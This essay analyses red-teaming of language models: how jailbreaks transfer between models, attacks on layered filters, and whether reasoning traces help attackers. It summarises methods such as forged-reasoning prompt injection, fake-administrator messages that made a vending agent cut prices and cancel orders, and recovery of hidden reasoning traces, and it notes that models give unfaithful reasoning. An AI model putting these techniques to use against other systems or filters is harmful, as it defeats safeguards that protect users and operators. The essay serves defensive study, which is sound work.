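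Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, saw little transfer to GPT-4, and stressed that their results did not contradict the earlier ones. Transfer to the open models was inconsistent. For Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the average share of harmful answers. The developers of these three had used preference optimization, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were more vulnerable.

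Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, partly because the attack was weak. After up to 24 hours of optimization on Llama 2 13B, suffixes raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. A suffix that barely works on the model it was optimized on is a poor test of whether two models share failures, and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues had shown that Llama 2 had many failures.

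### Attacks that work on one model only

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so attackers can also use images to jailbreak them. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used white-box gradients to design images that made such models answer harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was optimized against and took fewer than 500 gradient steps to find. But across more than 40 open models, the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the attacked model's language or vision component. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

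Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nearly identical models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. An image that raised the attacked model's score to about 87.5% also raised the scores of three models with the same starting weights but some extra training data, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Another test targeted the attacked model itself after three passes through the training data instead of one. Its score was about 40% under attack, compared with 30% without an attack.

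Attacking eight close relatives of the target together gave the best results, bringing the score on the target close to the maximum. The one exception was a relative trained in two stages instead of one. No image transferred to it, although it had started from the same weights.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Models trained on similar data learn similar relations between inputs and outputs, but their internal numbers can be arranged quite differently. An attack that changes the input can therefore transfer, while one that changes the internal numbers usually can't. In many vision-language models, a small adapter converts the image into numbers and passes them to the language model, so an image is more like a change to the language model's internal numbers than like text.

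A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into *H* internal numbers φ(*x*), then computes its output as a weighted sum, *w* · φ(*x*). A second network uses the internal numbers *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), where *Q* is a rotation, and adjusts its weights to *Q*ᵀ*w*. The rotations cancel:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack that changes *x* transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers, the first network's output moves by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ. When δ is the best attack on the first network and *Q* is a random rotation, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(π*H*)) times the effect on the first. With *H* = 4,096 internal numbers, a common size for a small language model, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the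 wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained models. Changes to the pixels transferred well between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, but changes to the internal layers mostly didn't. They also optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, so text attacks can transfer but often don't.

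A red team that writes text, with or without privileged information, is more likely to find attacks that outsiders could discover on a surrogate than one that uses its white-box access to alter embeddings or activations directly. The second kind of team may find failures that nobody could reproduce on another model, and that outsiders limited to ordinary inputs could not use on the target either.

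### Making a surrogate more like the target

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured which jailbreaks transfer between 20 open models, or 380 ordered pairs. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength was its average score on the first model of each pair, and it counted as a success on the second if its best score on that model was at least 0.5.

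To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly to it. They measured the models' similarity as the number of pairings on both models' lists divided by the number on either. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar.

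An attacker can make a surrogate more similar to its target. Angell and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate their targets' answers to 52,000 harmless requests. To preserve the surrogates' safety training, they also included the surrogates' own refusals of harmful requests. Training Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the average number of shared neighbors rose from about 44 in 100 to 59. In all three pairs they tested, white-box GCG attacks on the trained surrogate transferred to the target better than attacks on the original surrogate.

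The attacker in this experiment never sends the target a harmful request while building the surrogate. A company looking for abuse would see 52,000 ordinary questions, so account bans may protect less than they seem to. But the attacker needs the target's answers in bulk. The experiments also covered only open models of moderate size, and similarity between models did not explain everything, since some dissimilar models shared many failures.

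Many companies build products by giving a public model extra training, so some outside attackers can download a model closely related to their target, even if the company keeps its own weights secret. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether the public model's internal numbers could predict which jailbreaks would work on such a product. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time, even for a derived model that the researchers had left out when they trained the predictor. An attacker could use such predictions to choose which jailbreaks to try first.

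### Transfer against several layers of defense

Deployed systems often combine a model with separate filters, and a transfer attack has to get past all of them. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built such a system from open models. One filter checked the user's request and another checked the answer from the main model, Qwen3-14B. Both filters were copies of Gemma 2 9B prompted with instructions and examples, and were set strictly enough to block 15% of harmless requests. PAP, an existing black-box attack that rewords requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded on none of a set of clearly dangerous requests, even with 40 rewordings per request.

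STACK attacks a system's layers of defense one at a time and combines the results. In the black-box version, the attacker saw no probabilities but could tell which layer had blocked each try. The best of four attacks succeeded on 71% of requests within 40 rewordings. Developing the attacks took 507 hours of computing on H100 data-center chips.

In the transfer version, McKenzie and colleagues used a surrogate system to develop the parts of the attack aimed at the filters. They had white-box access to the surrogate's filters, which used a different model and simpler instructions than the target's. The attack took only 15 H100-hours and succeeded on 33% of requests, again within 40 rewordings. An outsider who used it would send the target few enough queries to have a fair chance of escaping notice. However, the researchers saved time by testing candidate attacks on each of the target's filters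 separately. Most outsiders couldn't do this and would have to try combinations on the whole system.

Knowing which layer blocked an input helps an attacker because it splits one hard search into several easier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one text in 1,000 gets past each of two filters. An attacker who knows which filter blocked a text needs about 1,000 tries for the first and 1,000 more for the second. An attacker who learns only that the attempt failed may need about a million tries to find a pair that works.

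The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't measure the value of this knowledge, though, because the more successful attack also involved practice on the real filters and used over 30 times as much computing power. A fair measurement would require running the same attack on the same system with and without the information, which the study did not do.

Outsiders may be able to learn which component blocked a query even without privileged access. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 reported this, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5 from side effects over successive queries. Bleichenbacher exploited the same kind of leak in error alerts. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every query through all the layers, so that a quick refusal doesn't reveal that the first filter blocked the query. They also suggest building filters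 from unpublished models or training them on private data to make attacks harder to transfer.

### GPT-Red's nine targets and the vending machine

The evidence from GPT-Red is mixed. In an early training run, Wallace and colleagues set the attacker against nine fixed target models, then tried each target's attacks on the other eight. They report that these attacks "do not always transfer well", but give no success rates in the text. They take this as a good sign because, in their view, it shows that the attacker learned about each target and adapted to it.

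An outsider working on a surrogate is unlikely to find an attack tailored to one unreleased model, so the result is less encouraging for a developer who hopes that inside and outside attackers find the same attacks. However, the inside attacker was rewarded only for breaking its target, not for finding attacks that worked elsewhere. The nine models may have shared many failures that this reward did not favor.

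Wallace and colleagues write that one type of GPT-Red attack works reliably on a wide range of models. In this type, the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. They also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models that were not used in that training. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. An outsider who practices on an older model may therefore find many attacks that fail on the newest one.

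GPT-Red did much better in the vending-machine trial, where it first practiced on a simulated copy. The machine's agent, made by Andon Labs, talks to customers in Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order. It used a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

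Wallace and colleagues present this as a test with incomplete knowledge of the target, and GPT-Red did lack full details of the agent's model and software. But OpenAI says the simulation "closely mirrors" the real deployment. Access to a copy that responds as the target would is a form of access to the target, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. The attacker can also fail on the copy any number of times without alerting anyone. The simulated and live agents were nearly the same target, unlike the nine models in the earlier test. Schaeffer and colleagues had found a similar contrast with image attacks, which failed on most models but worked when developed on eight close relatives of the target.

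The trial involved one agent and three goals, and OpenAI doesn't report any attempts made without the simulation, so it is unclear how much practicing there helped. A message from a fake administrator might have worked on the first try. If practice was essential, a customer without the simulation would have had to practice in Slack, where staff might notice the failed attempts, or build a simulation by guessing the agent's instructions and tools.

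How much of an advantage a simulation gives a red team over outsiders depends on the product. Outsiders may be unable to build an equally good simulation of an agent that one company runs for its own staff, but the advantage is smaller for a product on general sale because they can practice on the product itself. A developer could estimate the advantage by having the same attacker practice once on its internal simulation and once on the best copy an outsider could build, then comparing how many attacks succeed on the live system.

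## Does seeing the model's reasoning make attacks succeed more often?

When OpenAI's attacker practiced against Atlas, the simulator returned the target's reasoning along with its actions. An outsider with a good copy of a product can practice too, but usually without the full reasoning. OpenAI argues that the traces gave its attacker richer feedback than "a single pass/fail signal", which is surely true. But outsiders also get more than a pass or fail, because they can read the target's answers and watch what an agent does when they run it on their own account. The question is how much the reasoning adds to what they can already see.

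### What a failed attempt teaches

An attacker learns very little from a bare refusal when almost every attempt fails. If 99 attempts in 100 fail, the outcome of one attempt provides 0.08 bits of information on average, less than a tenth of what a coin flip provides. A reasoning trace can show which concern led the target to refuse, and whether it refused at once or came close to complying. The attacker can then change the part of the attempt that raised the concern instead of guessing.

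This should save queries before it does anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each revision of an attack works 10% of the time for an attacker who reads traces and 5% of the time for one who doesn't. The first attacker needs 10 tries on average and the second needs 20. Their final success rates depend on the number of tries:

| Tries allowed | Reads traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|
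| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

The reasoning traces would appear to help attackers a lot in a test that allowed 10 tries, but not at all in one that allowed 100. For traces to raise the final success rate however many tries were allowed, some attacks would have to be practically impossible to find without them.

### The same attack with and without traces

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with an automated jailbreak aimed at reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its refusals removed, writes the requests and revises them for up to ten queries, each in a new conversation. A successful attack on OpenAI's o4-mini cost about one cent in model fees.

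After a failed attempt, the attacker's next step depends on the target's response. If the target refused and showed its reasoning, the attacker revises the request to address the stated concern. If the target refused without showing its reasoning, the attacker starts again. If the target did not refuse but gave an unhelpful answer, the attacker makes the request clearer. Liang and colleagues hid the reasoning to measure how much it helps the attacker, who could then only start again or clarify the request.

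They ran both versions on three sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the answers. They reported percentages, from which the counts below follow.

| Target | Requests | Successes, traces visible | Successes, traces hidden | Average queries, visible | Average queries, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | AdvBench (50) | 50 (100%) | 48 (96%) | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini | StrongReject (54) | 52 (96.3%) | 51 (94.4%) | 1.35 | 1.42 |
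| o4-mini | HarmBench (50) | 50 (100%) | 48 (96%) | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AdvBench (50) | 48 (96%) | 46 (92%) | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | StrongReject (54) | 51 (94.4%) | 49 (90.7%) | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HarmBench (50) | 46 (92%) | 43 (86%) | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Hiding the reasoning traces reduced the number of successful attacks from about 297 of 308 (96%) to about 285 (93%). The attacks that still worked took 5% to 15% more queries on average. These averages include only attacks that the attacker model itself rated successful, so they leave out any requests on which it used all ten queries without reporting a success.

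The effect is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Hiding the traces lowered the attack's success rate on o4-mini by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and the rate moved by about 2 points when Liang and colleagues repeated the visible-trace attack with a new sample of requests. Still, success fell in all six comparisons when the traces were hidden. If traces made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, all six would fall once in 64 times.

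The test had little room to show a larger effect because, by the attacker's own scoring, 208 of the 308 attacks with visible traces worked on the first query, before there was any trace to read. The attacker used a trace in 51 of the other 100. Hiding the traces reduced successes by only about 12 overall, so another approach presumably worked on most of those 51 requests. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang and colleagues predict that many attacks on the better-defended models would fail if the traces were hidden, but their own test contradicts this.

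A rough outline of how one might reason through the task mattered far more. The attacker's own model writes this outline, and the attack builds its first request around it. Without the outline, the attack's success rate against o4-mini on AdvBench fell to 12%. An outsider can produce such an outline without seeing any of the target's reasoning.

These results don't show how much traces help a current inside attacker. Both targets date from the first half of 2025, and an attack that succeeds 96% of the time can hardly improve. The targets may also have returned summaries of their reasoning, which would leave out details that an inside attacker sees. And Qwen3-8B is worse at using traces than an attacker trained to do so. Against a target that resists nearly every attack, a trace might allow a few successes where there would otherwise be none.

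### Counting queries instead of successes

A second test measured how many queries an attack needs and found a much larger effect. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, and varied whether the attacker saw only the answer, the answer with output probabilities, the answer with the reasoning, or all three. The attacks tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or recover text it had been trained to forget. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

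Adaptive attacks, which revise each query based on the last response, needed about 1,000 queries when attackers saw only the model's answers, about 100 when they saw output probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information because they didn't use it.

Kaneko and Baldwin explain the savings with a formula for the smallest number of queries *N* an attacker needs:

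*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

Here ε is the acceptable chance of failure, and *I* is the average number of bits that one response reveals about what the attacker wants to know. With ε at 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. The formula then gives about 664 queries if each response reveals 0.01 bits, and about 13 if each reveals 0.5 bits.

The formula can't be a strict minimum, though. If an attacker wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, a single response can provide that one bit with no chance of error, yet the formula would still require seven queries to get the error down to 1%. The formula also equates finding a successful attack with learning a fact, which is only roughly right. But the measurements support the general pattern, since doubling the information per response roughly halved the number of queries for the adaptive attacks on all seven models.

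In this experiment, GPT-4o mini and the three OLMo 2 models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to think step by step. That instruction may itself have made some models easier to attack, since it can change how a model answers as well as what the attacker can read. For jailbreaks, a response also counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it as harmful, whether or not it would have been useful.

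The two studies differ widely on how many queries seeing the reasoning saves. Hiding it added at most 15% to the number of queries in Liang and colleagues' study, while showing it removed more than 90% in Kaneko and Baldwin's. This is probably partly because Liang and colleagues started with an attack that usually worked at once, so there were few queries to save, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin used older methods that needed hundreds of tries. A red team facing a well-defended model is closer to the second situation, but unlike current targets, most of the models in that study were not trained to reason before answering.

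Saving queries matters most to outsiders, who risk a ban with each failed attempt. If reasoning traces help mainly by saving queries, they help the red team that has them less than they would help an outsider.

### Successful attackers that happened to see reasoning

Some high success rates come from attackers who had access to the model's reasoning, but they don't show that the reasoning was responsible. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks using the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 displayed when it answered harmless questions. In January 2025, they tried 50 dangerous requests, presented as teaching material, on three OpenAI models, with ten attempts per request on o1 and o3-mini and five on o1-pro. The figures are shares of attempts.

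| Target | Request alone | With H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |

The attack worked extremely well, but Kuo and colleagues didn't test a version built without o1's reasoning. It might have worked almost as well with reasoning they had made up or taken from an open model. The o3-mini result suggests this. The API they used for o3-mini didn't display any reasoning, so they reused the material from o1. They describe this attack as slightly less effective than the one on o1, but by their own figures it succeeded more often and produced more harmful answers. The attacker needed an example of how such models reason, but it didn't have to come from the target.

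H-CoT collects the model's reasoning in advance from harmless conversations, which don't arouse suspicion, rather than reading a trace to find out why its last attempt failed. A company that hides only the reasoning behind its model's refusals would not prevent this.

GPT-Red's results raise a similar problem. OpenAI tested attackers on its own copy of a prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target first. GPT-Red, which was trained to do this, did best. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

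None of these comparisons isolates the effect of seeing the model's reasoning. Querying the target let GPT-5.5 discard bad drafts and gave it the tool's feedback, of which the reasoning was at most one part. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red then added a large amount of training. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, but it also tended to make more queries.

An attacker can learn a lot from queries without seeing the model's reasoning. In one example, GPT-Red found a target's secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. An attacker who sees only the target's answers can run the same kind of search. If each truthful yes-or-no answer halves the range, finding one of the 10,000 possible PINs takes at most 14 answers.

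OpenAI could measure how much the reasoning traces help the attacker by removing them from the tool's output, keeping everything else the same, and giving the same attacker the same number of queries. Ideally, it would also retrain the attacker without traces, because an attacker that has learned to depend on them might do badly when they disappear, which would make the traces seem more useful than they are.

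### When the trace leaves out the real reason

Traces are useful to an attacker only if they are related to what caused the target's behavior. Researchers call a trace faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they look for inconsistencies. For example, they add a hint to a question, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the trace mentions the hint.

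Chen and colleagues (2025) found that advanced reasoning models often don't mention hints that influenced their answers, according to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). The omissions may depend on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also produce misleading traces on standard test questions with no planted hints, although reasoning models did better than others.

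If the DeepSeek-R1 result carries over to attacks, traces would tend to show an attacker what made the target suspicious and omit what led it to comply. That is very uncertain, because a hint in a logic puzzle is quite unlike a planted instruction in an email. If it does carry over, an attacker that keeps answering the target's stated objections would produce better and better excuses, but might never notice that the length of a document or its place in the conversation had mattered more.

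The attack by Liang and colleagues shows how hard this mistake is to detect. When the attacker responded to a stated concern and the next attempt worked, the concern might have been the real obstacle, or the target might have complied with almost any rewording. A red team could check by making the same number of revisions without using the trace. If those work equally often, the stated concern was little help in choosing revisions.

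An unfaithful reasoning trace doesn't necessarily lower the attack success rate, since an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn to ignore misleading clues. It is more likely to hurt an attacker that follows a fixed rule, such as always addressing the concern stated in the trace.

### How private are hidden traces?

Outside attackers can sometimes see a model's reasoning too. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model on their own computer can read its full reasoning traces. If a company builds a product on such a model, outsiders can study how the model reasons about their attacks, though the company's instructions and extra training may change that reasoning in the product.

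OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning traces of their commercial models and show users at most a summary. But Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden traces from all three companies' systems using ordinary API access (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). They couldn't compare the recovered text with the originals, but on 120 programming problems, its length was usually close to the length the company had reported for the hidden trace.

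They also found that a trace could contain dangerous information even when the visible answer was a refusal. A red team that judges only the final answer would count such an attempt as a failure, although an outsider who recovered the trace would have the information.

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies fixed that flaw and describes another way to recover traces. On three open models, where the researchers could check the results, up to 66% of the recovered traces in their main test were nearly word for word, meaning that their length was within 10% of the original and at least 90% of the tokens matched. On five commercial models from Google and Anthropic, the researchers had to rely on reported lengths and summaries. One trace recovered from Gemini 2.5 had 33,463 tokens, compared with a reported 32,948. A similar length is weaker evidence than matching text,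 since a model could write a new explanation of about the right length.

Other methods produce reasoning that is less useful to an attacker. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes how to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a model's answers and summaries in order to train a competing model. Plausible reasoning may be good enough for that, but an attacker who wants to know why an attempt failed needs the target's own trace. Lu and colleagues compared visible reasoning with the hidden trace on open models, where they could record the trace. Their best method produced visible reasoning that overlapped with the hidden trace by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, but trying to expose the reasoning also changed it.

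Most of this work used mathematics, programming and science questions, whereas an outside attacker would need traces from their own failed attacks. Recovering each trace takes further requests to the company's models, which uses up some of the queries the trace might save. An inside attacker receives the trace along with the answer.

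## Do inside and outside attackers find the same failures?

Even if reasoning traces help an inside attacker succeed more often, the extra successes may come from failures that outsiders would never find. A developer who repairs only what the red team finds therefore needs to know how much the failures found by insiders and outsiders overlap. Developers could measure this overlap, but direct measurements are rare.

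### What makes a set of failures representative

A red team's findings are representative if they include the failures outsiders would find, in roughly the proportions in which outsiders would find them. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of the outsiders' failures that the red team also found. If *I* is the set of failures the insiders found and *O* the set the outsiders found,

coverage = |*I* ∩ *O*| / |*O*|

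Coverage ignores proportions. To compare those, let *r*ᵢ be the share of the red team's successful attacks that exploit failure *i*, and *o*ᵢ the same share for outsiders. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for every failure gives a measure of agreement, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the two sides have nothing in common:

agreement = Σᵢ min(*r*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has four failures:

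| The agent obeys | Share of outsiders' successful attacks | Share of red team's successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fake messages from an administrator | 50% | 10% |
| Instructions hidden in images | 35% | 0% |
| Fake error messages | 10% | 30% |
| Text that imitates its own reasoning | 5% | 60% |

The red team found three of the four failures that outsiders found, so coverage is 75%. Agreement is only 10% + 0% + 10% + 5%, or 25%. Assuming outsiders didn't change their attacks, a developer who repaired all three failures would stop 65% of the outsiders' successful attacks. A developer who repaired just the failure that the red team exploited most would stop only 5%.

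Both measures depend on what counts as the same failure. Two teams will almost never overlap if every differently worded attack counts separately, but they almost always will if "obeys planted instructions" counts as a single failure. A practical rule is to treat two attacks as one failure if a single repair would stop both. The developer also has to record who found what. A flowchart in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* does this by showing issues that people identified in one color and issues that automated methods identified in another.

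### Estimating how many failures remain

Coverage can only take account of failures that outsiders have already found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. For failures, this capture-recapture method needs three numbers: *n*₁ failures that insiders found, *n*₂ that outsiders found, and *m* that both found. The estimated total is

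*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the failures outsiders find are a fair sample of all the failures, insiders should have found about the same share of them, *m*/*n*₂, as of the total, *n*₁/*N*. Suppose insiders find 60 failures and outsiders find 40, including 24 that insiders also found. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24, or 100. The two teams have found 76 different failures between them, so about 24 remain undiscovered.

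An estimate of total failures based on the overlap between two teams' findings is too low if both teams favor the easy failures. Suppose a target has 50 easy failures and 200 hard ones, and each team independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 60 failures, of which 34 are the same. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 34, or about 106, when the true total is 250. Together the teams have found 86 different failures, so the developer would expect about 20 more when 164 remain.

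Teams that search in different ways cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose there are 100 failures of one kind and 100 of another. Insiders find 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, while outsiders find 10% of the first and 60% of the second. Each team finds 70 failures, but they have only 12 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 408 failures instead of 200.

| How the teams search | True total | Estimated total | Coverage |
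|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure is equally easy to find | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| Both favor easy failures | 250 | 106 | 57% |
| Each favors a different kind | 200 | 408 | 17% |

In general, let *p* be the chance that insiders find a given failure and *q* the chance that outsiders do. If the teams work independently, the estimate comes out at about

*N* × mean(*p*) × mean(*q*) / mean(*p* × *q*)

This equals *N* only if *p* and *q* are uncorrelated across failures. Both problems probably occur at once, because everyone tries the well-known tricks first and privileged access may then lead insiders to different failures. A developer can't tell in advance which error will be larger.

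Estimating easy and hard failures separately helps. In the earlier example, the easy group gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 and the hard group gives 20 × 20 / 2 = 200, both correct. But this requires sorting the failures by difficulty first, and the estimate for the hard group depends on only two shared failures. If there had happened to be only one, the estimate would have been 400.

### Forged reasoning, found from both sides

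The best-documented failure that both inside and outside attackers found is that models obey text written to look like their own reasoning. GPT-Red started training with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and began forging reasoning only later. According to OpenAI's announcement, forged-reasoning attacks had success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues write that the idea was new to them when GPT-Red found it, and that another team discovered it at about the same time.

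*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) starts from a theory about why prompt injection works. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers that show which parts come from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspected that models rely less on the markers than on the style of the text. If so, an outsider who imitated the style of a model's reasoning could get the model to trust the text as it trusts its own conclusions.

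Ye and colleagues needed examples to write in that style. Anyone can read the reasoning of open-weight models, which include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For models that hide their reasoning, they wrote prompts that made some of it appear in the visible answer. The styles of several model families were so similar that one set of examples worked for most of the models. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used the examples to write false reasoning that ended with the conclusion that a harmful request was allowed.

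The attack used black-box access without output probabilities. It sent one message per request, with no practice on the target and no revisions. Ye and colleagues tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models, and it succeeded 60% of the time overall. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for three sizes of GPT-5. The same requests without forged reasoning succeeded at most 4% of the time. Without changes, the attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on models from three other companies.

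In a second test, an agent had to summarize a web page containing a planted instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The instruction alone worked on 26% of 100 pages for gpt-oss-20b and on at most 2% for the other models. With forged reasoning added, it worked on 56% to 70%, depending on the model.

Ye and colleagues then checked whether the style or the argument was responsible. They had the forged reasoning rewritten in ordinary prose while keeping the same argument, and the success rate on harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single two-word phrase typical of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning reduced the success rate on that model from 61% to 42%. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones.

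Ye and colleagues used white-box access only to explain the result. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models to identify which part of a conversation the model took a piece of text to be. On average, the classifier gave forged reasoning a 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's actual reasoning. When they grouped 626 attempts by this probability, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%.

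Outsiders therefore didn't need an inside attacker's privileges to find one of GPT-Red's most effective attacks. They needed examples of the style, which they could get from public models. If GPT-Red did learn the style from private traces, reading them saved it some work but didn't reveal an attack that outsiders couldn't find.

### What one shared discovery proves

A single match is weak evidence about coverage. Even if a red team had found only 5% of the outsiders' failures, a failure picked at random from the outsiders' list would have a 1 in 20 chance of being shared. Ten matches in ten random picks would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be less than 1 in 20 if coverage were below 74%. This failure also wasn't picked at random, but came to notice because both teams had found it and one of them added a footnote about the other. If only outsiders had found it,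 Wallace and colleagues would have had nothing to compare.

Forged reasoning also seems to be one of the easier failures to find. Kuo and colleagues had already published jailbreaks built from displayed reasoning in February 2025, and people in a public competition late that year used fake reasoning too. Since several groups found it within about a year, it probably belongs with the 50 easy failures in the earlier example, where overlap is high even though most of the hard failures remain unfound.

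The discoveries may not have been entirely independent either. Ye and colleagues cite Kuo and colleagues' work as an attack on reasoning, and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, whose training data may have included published work on such attacks. If both sides learned from the same papers, they found the same failures partly because those failures were already known, and they might overlap less on failures that nobody has written about.

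### What people found in a public competition

Competitions can supply a much larger sample of outsiders' attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are a better way to measure how defenses will hold up against real adversaries, who keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to each target.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

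In each scenario, participants wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email. They could see the whole conversation up to that point, the tools the agent had used, and the exact action they had to trigger. They could not see the full tool descriptions, and the organizers disguised the models' names. Participants saw the agent's response after each attempt and could make several attempts before submitting one for judging. Dziemian and colleagues describe no limit on attempts. In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden, so it didn't count if the agent mentioned the harmful action to the user.

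Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, compared with 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates look low because they count every failed draft. In the main rounds, at least one participant broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text, because real attackers would know less about the conversation and the goal. They had also asked companies to turn off any separate filters. But participants who know more than real attackers can still miss attacks that someone else would find. Successes on every model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate until the end. Many of them may have reused the same few failures, so we can't tell from the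 steady rate how many failures were left.

The competition also shows how much the failures outsiders find depend on who takes part. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The attacks in the largest group told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63 of them. Three other groups also had a single author each, and the fifth had several. Without those four people, the competition might have missed four of its five most widely applicable groups of attacks, and a red team that didn't know about them would have appeared to have better coverage.

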